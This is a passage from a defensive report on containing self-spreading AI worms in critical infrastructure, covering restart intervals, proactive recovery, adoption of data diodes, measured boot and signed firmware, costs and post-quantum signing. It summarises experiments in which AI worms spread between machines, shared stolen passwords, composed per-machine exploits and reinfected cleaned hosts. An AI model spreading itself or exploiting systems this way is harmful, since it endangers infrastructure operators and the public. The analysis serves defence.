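The same calculation shows why restarts could not have stopped the earlier worms. Machines would have had to restart every 12 seconds on average to stop Slammer, and every 110 minutes to stop Mirai. For Code Red, the growth curve fitted by Moore and colleagues implies a restart about every 38 minutes. Regular restarts are a realistic defence only against worms that take days to spread, as the AI worms tested so far have.

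### Where the model goes wrong

In the model, machines restart at random times, so some run far longer than average between restarts. Under a fixed rota, every machine restarts exactly every T days, with the restarts spread evenly over time. A newly infected machine is then halfway to its next restart on average, so it stays infected for an average of only T/2 days. In the illustration, this raises the longest safe interval from 4.3 to 8.7 days. A fixed rota helps much less when restarts are rare, since a monthly rota would still leave about 83% of machines infected.

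Another assumption is that every machine is equally likely to infect every other, and that all restart at the same average rate. Internal firewalls can keep a worm within one section of the network, which makes infection less even and helps the defender. Unequal restart rates work against the defender. Suppose 90 of 100 machines restart daily and the other ten never do. The average restart rate is almost four times the threshold, but the worm survives. It ends up on all ten machines that never restart, and from there infects two or three of the others each day. An operator should therefore look first at the machines that restart least often.

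In the model, the worm also has no memory of earlier infections. The Toronto worm was slow to work out an attack, but it would not necessarily have to repeat that work on a machine it had already broken into. Guan and colleagues designed its copies to share any passwords they found. If the clean image contains the same password, the second infection might take minutes instead of hours. Nobody has measured this for an AI worm, but in the model, faster reinfection would mean that *b* rises during the outbreak.

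If a GPU server's disk is write-protected, a restart erases an AI worm's code and also its model weights, which a conventional worm doesn't have. To reinfect the server, the worm has to send the weights again, and this could take hours over a slow link.

Finally, the Toronto worm's growth differed from the model's assumptions. It spread roughly linearly at first, then slowed as the machines still uninfected became harder to break into. It took about five days to reach half of 33 machines, or a little over three machines a day. If a worm gained three machines a day however many it already controlled, it would have no threshold. Daily restarts would hold it to about three machines and weekly restarts to about 20, though a worm with only three copies left might die out by chance. The experiment included no restarts, so these figures are only a rough guide.

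### Restarting everything at once

With staggered restarts, a machine that comes back clean always has infected neighbours still running. If the owner instead switches off every machine before switching any back on, a worm that exists only in memory has no running copy left on the network, however fast it spreads.

Sending every machine a restart command at the same moment is not enough, because a laptop may be running again within a minute, while an infected server is still shutting down and can reinfect it. The shutdown also has to include printers, cameras and the servers' management controllers. The network must stay disconnected from outside until the owner has patched the machines or changed the stolen passwords, because otherwise the worm can return the way it first came.

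A single missed machine can reinfect the rest. If the owner of 1,000 machines leaves one infected machine running, and the worm again doubles every three days at first, it will be back on about half of them after 30 days. In one of the Toronto group's runs, a single overlooked copy started a second wave in the same way. A machine with writable storage is just as dangerous even if the owner switches it off, because a worm on its disk can start again when the machine does.

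### Servers that return to a clean copy on a timer

In the early 2000s, Yih Huang and Arun Sood of George Mason University began to develop self-cleansing intrusion tolerance, which builds regular restarts into the service itself. It assumes that attackers will sometimes get in, and limits how long they can stay. Several copies of a server run as virtual machines. A controller puts one online for a short time, which can be only minutes, and then replaces it with a clean one, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. Visitors to a website should notice little, because a fresh copy is always ready. The controller is cut off from the outside network, so an intruder in one of the servers should not be able to stop the rotation.

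That suits a website whose pages seldom change. A service that stores data must also ensure that the restarted copy has the right data. In 2000 Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method called proactive recovery. At least four machines run the same service, and a user accepts an answer only if enough of them agree. A hardware timer regularly interrupts each machine and starts a recovery program from read-only memory. The machine restarts with clean code, uses a hash tree (the structure dm-verity also uses) to compare its data with the others', and replaces anything that is wrong.

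Castro and Liskov proved that such a service keeps giving correct answers no matter how many intrusions occur over its lifetime, as long as attackers control fewer than a third of the machines within any one recovery period. A file server they built on the same system ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary file servers that kept no extra copies.

The proof helps little if all the machines have the same flaw, because a worm that can take over one can take over the rest before the next recovery. Researchers have therefore proposed running different operating systems on the machines, or compiling the program differently each time a machine restarts. This makes it less likely that one exploit works everywhere, but it does least to hinder an AI worm that composes a separate attack for each machine.

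An attacker may also be able to delay the recoveries, so Paulo Sousa and colleagues at the University of Lisbon argued that the timing must depend on a trusted component that the attacker cannot reach. Their design needs four machines to tolerate one compromised machine, and six to do so while another is restarting. In 2018, a group at Johns Hopkins University tried a control system based on these ideas at a power plant in Hawaii, so the approach is not limited to web servers.

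Nobody has tested an AI worm against either kind of system. Each copy in Palisade's experiments took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, so a server that returned to a clean image every five minutes would probably have interrupted the setup. The worm could still steal data in those five minutes, or replay an attack it had worked out earlier.

### Equipment that cannot restart often

Office computers can restart every night, and cloud companies can replace a web server without interrupting the website, but much of the equipment that runs physical processes must run for months or years without stopping. American nuclear reactors usually run for 18 to 24 months between refuelling shutdowns, and many refineries run for several years between major overhauls. If a plant's controllers restarted only every 18 months, the share infected by the three-day worm in the illustration would level off at more than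 99%.

Other equipment can restart only with a substitute in place. A hospital cannot restart a ventilator while a patient depends on it. A grid operator who restarts a protection relay, the device that disconnects a faulty power line, needs a second relay to protect the line in the meantime. The central routers of a telephone or internet network also need a backup to carry their traffic.

Plants often install critical controllers in pairs, so one can take over if the other fails. An engineer can restart them in turn without stopping the process. But the controllers have to exchange data to stay in step, and the one still running may infect the other as soon as it restarts. To clear a worm from both, the engineer would have to keep the restarted controller disconnected until the other had shut down. Between that shutdown and the reconnection, nothing would control the process unless the plant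 could run it by hand.

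## How much critical infrastructure could adopt these measures

No published census shows how many critical sites have write-protected firmware, measured boot, read-only storage or data diodes. Many operators could not complete one accurately because they do not know everything they own. The UK NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* explains that industrial networks are often so large, old and complex that their owners lack a complete picture. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 68% of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every connected device.

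Any single percentage for how much critical infrastructure could adopt these measures would be a guess, but we can set limits. Almost every site has some protection it could turn on without buying anything, such as a controller's key switch. Most plants could add a one-way link where they only send readings out, but not where someone outside has to control the equipment. Most owners could get write-protected or signature-checked firmware only when they replace old controllers, which may take 15 years or more.

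### What owners have, could turn on or would have to buy

| Mechanism | Already in use | Present but switched off | Possible with new equipment | Impractical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-protected or signed firmware | Large cloud companies' servers, many newer PCs | Boards with an unused write-protect jumper or an open firmware lock | Controllers that accept unsigned firmware | A physical lock on unstaffed equipment that needs frequent fixes |
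| Measured boot | Some company PCs and cloud servers | Computers with a TPM but no verifier to read its reports | Computers without a TPM, most older controllers | Blocking a machine that a process cannot run without |
| Read-only storage and key switches | Controllers with the key in Run, kiosks, diskless computers | Controllers with the key in Remote or Program | Controllers without a switch | Databases, patient records, programs that engineers change daily |
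| One-way links | Nuclear plants, some other industrial sites | Rarely applies, since a diode is a separate device | Links that only carry readings or logs | Remote control, telephone and internet traffic |

The same site can fall into several of these groups. A waterworks might leave its controllers' key switches in Remote, run its operator screens on a PC with an unused TPM, and depend on a two-way radio link to a reservoir. It could turn the switches to Run today if its engineers can do without remote programming, but it could not put a data diode on the radio link without losing control of the reservoir's pumps.

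### One-way gateways in the SANS surveys

The best available figure for one-way links comes from a survey of industrial security professionals by the SANS Institute, an American company that trains security specialists. *SANS 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* (Christopher, 2024) covers more than 530 respondents around the world. Of those who answered a question about security technologies, 40.3% had a one-way gateway between their control systems and riskier networks, and another 22.7% wanted to add one within 18 months.

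The percentages published for that question are consistent with 273 answers, so about 110 people reported having a one-way gateway and 62 planned one. If all the plans had gone ahead, the share would have reached 63% by spring 2026. SANS has not published a figure that would show whether it did. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) gives no figure for one-way gateways, and published accounts of *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (SANS Institute, 2026) do not mention one.

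Earlier growth was slow. SANS Institute's *A SANS 2021 Survey* (2021) found that the share with a gateway had risen by 5.5 percentage points in two years. The researchers had expected a higher share, given the industry's interest in isolation.

The 40.3% is a share of respondents, so an electricity company with 200 substations and one gateway counts the same as a company with a gateway at every site. A gateway also protects only the link it is on, and Christopher's 2024 survey found that only 53% of respondents had documented all their industrial networks' outside connections. In the same survey, 22% had at least one industrial system connected to both the plant and office networks, or directly on the office network. About a third of that group had safety systems there too.

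Many links could not become one-way because they must carry commands inwards. Among the survey's respondents who used cloud services for industrial systems, 32% used them to control operations and 28% to control field devices. Monitoring equipment, which an outward-only link could support, was more common, at 56%. Respondents could choose several uses, so some used cloud services for both monitoring and control.

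### Why respondents are better protected than most sites

People who answer a long survey about industrial security usually have security as part of their job. In 2024, 63% of Christopher's respondents worked for organisations with a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks. The survey may miss small operators, such as a waterworks whose only operator also repairs the pumps.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a country has 100 large operators, of which 40 have a data diode, and 900 small ones, of which 18 do. The true share is 58 out of 1,000, or 5.8%. If half the large operators answer a survey but only ten of the small ones do, about 20 of the 60 respondents, or 33%, will have a diode. Nobody knows the real response rates, so the SANS figure cannot be corrected this way. It is probably an upper limit for industrial operators in general.

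Companies that sell security equipment also publish surveys, which need more caution because frightening results help sales. Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has* (2026) reports that 58% of 2,000 business and technology leaders had suffered an attack affecting their operations in the past year. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 34% of respondents to SANS's 2026 survey had an industrial cyber incident in a similar period, up from 22% in 2025. The gap does not prove that Claroty, which sells protection for this kind of equipment, exaggerated, because the two surveys questioned different people and used different wording. Security companies also sponsor SANS's surveys.

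Answers also depend on the respondent's position in the organisation. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that every security chief who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the office network. Among the 696 practitioners in the main 2026 survey, only 15% said they could safely run critical processes by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. The sample of security chiefs was small, but the contrast is a reason to distrust adoption figures that come only from senior managers.

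### Computers with a TPM and Secure Boot

Most PCs sold in recent years contain a TPM and support Secure Boot, because Microsoft requires both for Windows 11. However, owners can run Windows 11 with Secure Boot turned off, and a TPM does little to contain a worm unless another machine checks the TPM's reports.

One of the few large counts of TPMs dates from 2021, when Lansweeper, which sells software for listing a company's equipment, examined about 30 million Windows devices at 60,000 organisations worldwide. About 53% of the workstations had the TPM version that Windows 11 needs, switched on. Another 28% had no TPM or had it switched off, and the count did not separate the two. Only about 1.5% of physical servers met the same requirement.

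These shares have probably risen a good deal since then, as companies have replaced computers that could not run Windows 11. Microsoft ended free support for most editions of Windows 10 in October 2025. But the count covers Lansweeper's customers, mostly in offices, so it is weak evidence about control rooms, where a computer may run the same version of Windows for 15 years.

No public figure shows how many critical sites check TPM reports remotely.

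### Controllers and their long lives

The use of signed firmware is even harder to measure. In SANS's 2024 survey, 37.4% of respondents used some form of firmware security for industrial equipment, and 31.5% planned to. The category included "software authentication and/or validation", so it would cover an engineer who checks a downloaded file before installing it, even if the controller would accept any firmware. The share of installed controllers that accept only signed firmware is unknown.

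Research on individual products suggests that unsigned firmware was still common a few years ago. In 2022 the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a set of 56 flaws in industrial products from ten manufacturers. About a fifth of the flaws let an attacker alter firmware. Forescout had looked for products with weak designs, so the figure doesn't show what share of all products, or of controllers in use, have this kind of flaw.

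Old industrial controllers will remain in use for a long time. The *SANS 2019 State of OT/ICS Cybersecurity Survey* put the expected life of an industrial control system at one to two decades, in line with NIST's figures. Suppose that every new controller had signed firmware from the end of 2027, and that owners replaced each controller after exactly 15 years, with replacements spread evenly over time. Half the installed controllers would have signed firmware by mid-2035, and all of them by the end of 2042. With a 20-year life, the last old controller would be replaced at the end of 2047. An office that replaced its computers every five years, also spread evenly, would have replaced them all by the end of 2032.

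An owner can replace controllers sooner, but usually only while the process is shut down, and the maker of the existing system may have to do the work. Zorz reports that 58% of respondents to SANS's 2026 survey would be out of operation within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared, and 10% could continue indefinitely. Operators this dependent on one supplier probably have to wait for that supplier to offer signed firmware or a write switch.

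Until old equipment is replaced, a barrier outside it may be more practical. UK NCSC (2026) advises operators to treat products that no longer receive security updates as untrusted and not to rely on them for security. A data diode is a separate device, so it can protect a 20-year-old controller without modifying it. However, the agency regards separating old equipment from other networks as temporary and wants owners to set a date for replacing the equipment.

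### Nuclear power and electricity grids

Nuclear power is the only sector here with an official count of sites under rules that favour one-way links, with 55 operating US plants. The schedules those plants agreed with the regulator made a one-way barrier one of the first tasks, due by the end of 2012. Most of them therefore probably have at least one diode, but no public document gives the number of diodes or of plants that rely on an air gap instead.

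The US figure cannot be assumed to hold for nuclear plants elsewhere, because about 30 countries operate reactors under their own rules. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published measures in 2014 that call for a physically one-way connection when industrial systems in the most critical class, nuclear or not, send data to an office network.

Reactors suit one-way links because operators control them from a room on the site. Much of the rest of the electricity system is controlled remotely. A grid operator has to match supply to demand continuously, partly by sending new output targets to power stations every few seconds. It also opens and closes circuit breakers at unstaffed substations. Making those links one-way would stop the operator from doing this work.

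The same power station may have another link that carries readings to its owner's office, and a diode could protect that link. North American rules give owners a reason to install one. The mandatory NERC CIP standards, which cover the high-voltage grid and larger power stations, apply some requirements only to systems that outsiders can reach over a two-way network connection. An outward-only link does not count as a two-way connection, so a diode can reduce the owner's paperwork as well as the risk.

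There is no public count of how many power stations have taken that option. Local distribution companies, which deliver electricity to homes, are mostly outside the North American standards. Their equipment is more scattered and usually depends on remote control, so fewer of their links could become one-way.

### Pipelines, hospitals, telephone networks and clouds

Long pipelines, like grids, need remote control. Controllers in one room may start pumps and close valves hundreds of kilometres away, and a safety shutdown cannot wait for somebody to drive there. The best place for a diode is therefore between the control centre and the company's business network.

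The May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline's business computers shows why that link matters. As a precaution, the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the eastern United States for about five days. If data could have passed only from the control network to the business network, Colonial would have had more reason to keep the pipeline running. It might still have shut the pipeline down, because it needed its business computers to bill customers.

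Hospitals can use one-way links for very little, because most clinical work needs data to travel in both directions. When a doctor orders a scan, the scanner receives the patient's details and sends the images back to the patient's record. An infusion pump may receive new drug limits over the same network on which it reports its status. A hospital could use a one-way link to send out building alarms or security logs.

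Measured boot is more promising for a hospital's office computers than for its medical devices, because the manufacturer controls a device's software. The FBI warned in 2022 that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years. A hospital that bought a scanner in 2020 may have to wait until the 2030s or later for a model with protected firmware. There is no public count of how many devices already have protected firmware.

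A telephone or internet company cannot make its main links one-way, because its business is carrying traffic in both directions. But it can choose routers that use a hardware root of trust to check their firmware. The Cisco firewalls compromised in 2025 lacked this feature. The amount of old equipment still in telephone networks is not public.

Large cloud companies have gone furthest in adopting protected firmware. They can install their own security chips in every new server they order, and they replace servers far more often than a waterworks replaces controllers. However, the evidence comes mainly from the companies' own descriptions, and none publishes the share of its servers that have such a chip. Smaller hosting companies buy standard servers and get whatever protection the manufacturer included.

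Many of the GPUs that an AI worm needs are in large cloud data centres, where protected firmware is probably most common. Smaller operators of GPU servers may have weaker protection, but nobody has counted how many do.

### Small water utilities

The gap between large and small operators is clearest in the water sector. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly four in five serve 3,300 people or fewer. Many of these have a handful of staff and no security specialist. One operator may look after several sites and depend on remote control to avoid driving between them.

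The evidence covers mainly larger systems. In November 2024 the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a scan of 1,062 drinking water systems that each served at least 50,000 people. The scan found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 systems (about 9%), which together served nearly 27 million people. It covered only what was visible from the internet, so it could not show whether controllers' key switches were set to Run or whether a data diode protected them.

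EPA inspectors look inside utilities but mostly check basic duties. In May 2024 the agency reported that over 70% of the water systems inspected since September 2023 had broken a law requiring risk assessments and emergency plans. Some had never changed default passwords, and some let all their staff share one login. Inspectors did not choose systems at random, so the 70% figure is not a national estimate. But a utility that has not changed its default passwords is unlikely to maintain a list of approved boot measurements.

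That law covers only systems serving more than 3,300 people, which leaves out most utilities. Covered systems had to certify a new risk assessment by a deadline that depended on their size, the last being 30 June 2026. In March 2023 EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of all public water systems. It withdrew the instruction that October, after several states and two water industry associations sued.

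Money for security is also short in sectors other than water. In SANS Institute's *SANS ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey* (2023), 22% of respondents had no budget for industrial security, up from 8% a year earlier. In Christopher's 2025 survey, 60% of respondents blamed gaps in their remote-access controls on a lack of time, money or staff, and 46% blamed old equipment. Most of these respondents work for organisations that can at least assign someone to security.

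Expertise may be scarcer than equipment. *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance*, a page from the diode seller Waterfall Security, describes the guidance as fairly abstract and says the smallest industrial sites generally lack the expertise to understand it. The company offers small gateways as well as large ones, so the obstacle it describes is expertise rather than product size.

A small utility would probably gain most from steps that need no specialist upkeep. It can take its controllers off the internet and turn their keys to Run. With the keys in Run, a contractor has to visit to change a program, so this suits a utility that changes its programs once or twice a year. A diode may also suit a treatment works that only sends readings to a town office. Remote attestation is a poor fit, because somebody has to keep the list of approved values up to date.

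Several utilities could share a specialist who installs the same setup at each. A state or a large neighbouring utility might pay for this, but nobody has published a trial showing how many small systems could then adopt diodes or measured boot.

### Legal pressure in late 2026

Governments have started to require better protection of industrial equipment, but they seldom name the hardware.

| Rule | Applies to | Key dates | What it requires |
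|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear cybersecurity rule | 55 operating plants | Issued 2009 | An approved plan, with one-way links as an accepted method |
| NERC CIP-010 | Larger North American grid systems | Software checks since 1 October 2020 | Checking the source and integrity of updates where possible |
| TSA pipeline directives | US pipelines named as critical | First issued 2021, then renewed | Keeping industrial systems running safely if office systems are hacked |
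| UK telecoms security regulations | Public telephone and internet networks | 1 October 2022 | Measures to protect networks and equipment |
| US medical device law, section 524B | New connected devices | 29 March 2023 | Secure design, updates and a list of software components |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Larger operators in essential sectors | National laws due 17 October 2024 | Measures suited to the risk |
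| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most digital products sold in the EU | Reporting from 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Protection of programs from unauthorised changes, and security updates |

The Cyber Resilience Act is likely to have the widest effect on firmware, because it applies to manufacturers, so buyers do not each have to negotiate for protection. Makers of industrial controllers will have to protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Signature checks are an obvious way to meet these duties. The law does not require a write-protect switch, and manufacturers that can fix flaws only through updates have a reason to keep firmware rewritable.

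The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will not change equipment already installed. Its main duties apply to products placed on the EU market from 11 December 2027, and to older ones only if somebody substantially modifies them. A controller bought in November 2027 could therefore run without the new protections until the 2040s. The duty to report exploited flaws, which began in September 2026, does cover older products. Medical devices fall outside the Act because they have their own EU rules.

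In the United States, the law varies by sector and can change quickly. In November 2024 the Transportation Security Administration proposed permanent security rules for pipelines, which it estimated would cover only about 115 of more than 2,100 facilities and systems. After Chinese hackers broke into several telephone companies' networks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that such companies had a legal duty to secure their networks. It reversed that ruling in November 2025.

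Large buyers can set purchasing conditions without a new law. The US Defense Department has required a TPM in new computers, where one is available, under a March 2014 instruction. Such a rule increases the supply of suitable machines for everyone, but it does not ensure that anybody reads the TPM's reports. For industrial buyers, the UK NCSC points to CISA's *Secure by Demand*, which gives non-binding advice on what to look for in a new product.

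In SANS's 2025 survey, 58% of 330 respondents had at least one site under mandatory cybersecurity rules. Christopher reports that 72% had spent more on logging, monitoring and detection because of such rules, so the money may go to software that detects attacks before it goes to hardware that blocks them.

Regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and risks to safety. This comparison is based on few cases. If all 330 people answered, about 73 (22%) had an incident, of whom around nine reported financial losses or compromised data and six reported a risk to safety. Regulated sites may also have been better funded to begin with, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the rules reduced the harm.

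### What is known in each sector

In the table below, "measured" means somebody has published a count for the sector, and "inferred" means the entry is based on rules, product descriptions or how the sector works. The table omits SANS's 40.3% figure for one-way gateways because it combines many sectors.

| Sector | One-way links | Measured boot | Protected firmware | Read-only storage and key switches |
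|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Measured: 55 US plants under the rule. Inferred: most have a diode. Unknown: use elsewhere | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Electricity grids | Inferred: possible for reporting, not for remote control | Unknown | Inferred: limited by old equipment | Unknown |
| Pipelines | Inferred: possible between control centre and office | Unknown | Inferred: limited by old equipment | Unknown |
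| Water | Inferred: rare at small utilities | Inferred: rare at small utilities | Unknown | Inferred: often possible at once, but current use unknown |
| Hospitals | Inferred: impractical for most clinical work | Inferred: possible on office computers | Inferred: slow, as devices last 10 to 30 years | Inferred: impractical for patient records |
| Telecommunications | Inferred: impractical for customers' traffic | Unknown | Inferred: present in newer equipment | Unknown |
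| Cloud data centres | Inferred: impractical for most services | Inferred: common at the largest companies | Inferred: common at the largest companies | Inferred: possible for system images, not for customers' data |

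## What the protections cost, including slower repair

The hardware is often the smallest cost. A controller's key switch, for example, comes with the controller, and using it adds no expense until an engineer next has to change the program. The larger costs come later, from staff time, shutdowns and visits to equipment that nobody can repair remotely.

### Purchase and upkeep

Few makers of data diodes publish prices, so the figures below are rough market levels in US dollars, not the results of tenders.

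| Mechanism | Purchase | Main continuing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-built data diode | Under $200 in parts, plus two small computers | An engineer who understands it |
| Commercial diode with proxy software | A few thousand to several hundred thousand per link | Support contract, changes to the proxies |
| TPM or similar chip | A few dollars, usually included in the computer's price | Firmware updates |
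| Remote attestation | Often nothing for the software | Keeping the approved measurements current |
| Write blocker for a disk | A few hundred | A visit for each change |
| New industrial controller | A few hundred to tens of thousands | Engineering, testing and a shutdown |

The physical barrier costs little. Story and den Besten built a diode from media converters, which sell for a few tens of dollars each, and a fibre splitter, which costs less. But if an engineer paid $75 an hour spends two weeks setting up and testing the link, the labour costs $6,000, or 30 times the price of the parts. A commercial product costs more partly because it includes tested proxies for industrial databases and support when they fail. An owner who only exports a log file may not need these, but one who copies a large historian probably does.

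Attestation similarly costs little to buy but takes staff time to run. Keylime, an open-source verifier, is free, and some cloud companies include attestation in the price of a server. But a company with 20 models of computer, each with four firmware updates and 12 kernel updates a year, would have to approve 320 new sets of measurements annually. At an hour each, that is about two months' work for one person, not counting time spent investigating false alarms.

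For controllers, the shutdown can cost far more than the equipment. A 1,000-megawatt power station produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at $40 per megawatt-hour an extra day out of service loses $960,000 in sales. An owner can avoid most of this loss by waiting for a planned shutdown. ABB, which sells industrial equipment and maintenance, put the typical cost of unplanned downtime at about $125,000 an hour in its 2023 survey of plant maintenance managers. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of a planned replacement, and ABB benefits if customers fear downtime.

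The European Commission's 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act gives one of the few official estimates of what it costs to build security into products. It puts manufacturers' compliance costs at up to €29 billion, about 2% of the market's €1,485 billion turnover. That figure covers every duty in the law, from documentation to reporting flaws, so protected firmware alone should cost less.

### When repair needs a person

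Protections that stop malware from changing a device remotely often stop its owner from repairing it remotely too. A physical write switch, for example, blocks the manufacturer's fixes as well as worms. This drawback is hard to judge at purchase because it depends on how often the device will need fixing and how far away it is.

An accident in July 2024 gives an idea of the scale. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update to the data that its Falcon program uses to detect attacks. Windows computers that received it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks were among those affected. CrowdStrike's *To Our Customers and Partners* (2024) confirmed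 that the outage was not a cyberattack.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but this did not help computers that crashed before they could download the correction. Some downloaded it after several restarts. For many others, somebody had to start the computer in a special mode or from a USB stick and delete one file. If the disk was encrypted, they usually also needed its recovery key, and some organisations kept those keys on servers that had crashed too. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help. A log of the response in CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024) first mentions an automated repair service from CrowdStrike on 23 July, four days after the failure.

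The recovery was faster than some people expected. Shortly after the outage, Foley (2024) wrote in *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown* that a full cleanup might take weeks or even months. By 25 July, more than 97% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were online, according to its chief executive. Six days is still a long time for a hospital or an airline. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses.

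The disks had no hardware lock, and the repair took a few minutes once somebody reached the machine. But at 15 minutes each, repairing all 8.5 million machines by hand would have taken more than two million hours, or over 1,000 people working for a year. The work went quickly because thousands of organisations did it at the same time, mostly in buildings where they already had staff.

Physical switches cost more to use on unstaffed equipment because someone must travel to operate them before each update. A water company with 200 pumping stations might pay only a few dollars for each station's switch, but if a visit costs $300, one round of updates costs $60,000 and four rounds a year cost $240,000.

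Owners can reduce visits by keeping a separate channel for remote repair, such as a server's BMC. During the CrowdStrike outage, administrators could use such channels to fix servers in distant data centres. But attackers can use the same channel to infect a healthy machine, as the attacks on BMCs have shown. The owner has to decide for each device whether avoiding a possible visit is worth the risk of leaving that channel open.

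### Flaws that stay in the chip

Nobody can correct code in ROM without replacing the chip, even by visiting the site. Researchers have found serious flaws in the ROM of very widely sold products.

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the ROM that starts Apple's iPhones and iPads. The flaw affected chips from the A5 to the A11, which Apple used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. An attacker needs to connect a cable to the device, and the effect ends when the device restarts normally. Apple could not repair the phones it had already sold, but its chips from the A12 onwards do not have the flaw. Some Macs have the same permanent flaw in their T2 security chip, which Apple had added to protect the start-up process.

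Intel disclosed a flaw in its Management Engine, CVE-2019-0090, in May 2019 and released firmware updates to limit it. In March 2020 the security company Positive Technologies reported that the underlying mistake was in the ROM of almost all Intel chipsets from the previous five years. The updates blocked a known way for software on the machine to exploit the flaw, but they could not correct the ROM. Intel said the remaining attacks required physical access and special equipment. Positive Technologies was more worried because it thought an attacker might extract a key that Intel used across a whole generation of chipsets and then impersonate genuine hardware.

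Neither flaw gives a worm an obvious way to spread, because a worm cannot plug in a cable. But the flaws are permanent, so an owner who considers one unacceptable has to buy a new device, perhaps years before the old one would have worn out. A larger program in ROM is more likely to contain such a mistake, which is a good reason to put only the first few steps of start-up there.

### Less time to install a patch

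Slow repair matters more now that attackers exploit flaws sooner. The security company Mandiant found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixed fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks attacks on published flaws, found that attacks had begun on or before the day of publication for 32% of the flaws newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2025.

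AI cannot explain most of that fall, because models were still poor at writing exploits in 2023. They have since made the work much cheaper. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes an AI system that took published descriptions of 841 flaws and produced working demonstrations of 51% of them, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Demonstrating a flaw in a prepared test environment is easier than attacking a defended network. But Halstead and Righetti say that models became dramatically better at developing exploits in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so the 2025 result is probably well below what current models can do. The Toronto worm also used flaws only weeks old.

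For the water company, the delay may matter more than the travel cost. Two technicians each visiting four stations a day would need 25 working days to update all 200. If attacks begin five working days after the patch comes out, 160 stations will still be unpatched. A company that could update every station over the network might finish in a night.

How much this delay matters depends on what the locked code does. If the code handles messages from the network, a worm can exploit a flaw in it again after each restart, so the owner needs the patch quickly. If the code only starts the processor and then hands over control, a worm may have no way to reach the flaw, and the patch can wait for the next scheduled visit.

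### What to lock and what to leave changeable

The best candidates for a lock are therefore small pieces of code that seldom change and never handle data from outside.

| Layer | How often it needs to change | Protection that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| First start-up code | Ideally never | ROM |
| Recovery firmware | Every few years | Physical write-protect switch |
| Main firmware | A few times a year | Signed updates, plus a switch where staff are on site |
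| Update keys and lists of forbidden boot software | Rarely, but sometimes urgently | Signed changes, with a way to replace the keys |
| Operating system and network programs | Monthly or more often | Signed images that the owner can replace remotely |
| Control program in a PLC | Once or twice a year at many small sites | Key switch in Run |
| Direction of a link that only reports readings | Almost never | Data diode |

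The entries in the table would vary by site. At a factory that adjusts its control programs every day, the key switch will be a constant nuisance, even with an engineer in the building. A physical lock causes little trouble at a remote station whose firmware has not been updated for eight years, though the owner should first check whether there have been no updates because the code is sound or because the manufacturer has stopped looking for flaws.

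Keys and lists of forbidden software rarely change, but locking them can block a necessary update. Microsoft's 2026 certificate change, for example, needed storage that the firmware could still rewrite.

### Signing keys fixed in silicon

Many manufacturers burn the public key that checks signed updates, or a fingerprint of that key, into fuses in the chip, and put the checking program in ROM. This prevents malware from substituting its own key. The method is safe only while the private key stays secret and nobody can calculate it from the public key.

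Today's computers would take an impractically long time to calculate a private key for the common signature schemes, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but a large enough quantum computer could do it. NIST has therefore standardised post-quantum schemes, which should resist both kinds of computer. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) set out NIST's plan for the change in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* and list code signing among the uses to consider. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030. A controller bought in December 2026 and kept for 15 years would still be running in 2041.

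AI has made the timetable less certain. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a press release quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), it attributed the new urgency partly to AI companies' discoveries about cryptography now in use. In a joint statement reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies have not published details of the AI companies' discoveries.

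A day later, NIST (2026) advised organisations to accelerate their move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also called for an urgent re-evaluation of earlier projections in light of AI's growing power as an analytic tool. None of these statements includes a claim that anyone can forge firmware signatures today, but they are a reason for buyers to ask what would happen to a device if somebody could.

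The answer depends on which parts of the check the manufacturer can replace:

- **The key and the checking program are both replaceable.** The manufacturer can send a signed update that installs a post-quantum scheme. It has to arrive before the old scheme fails, because afterwards an attacker could sign a convincing update too.
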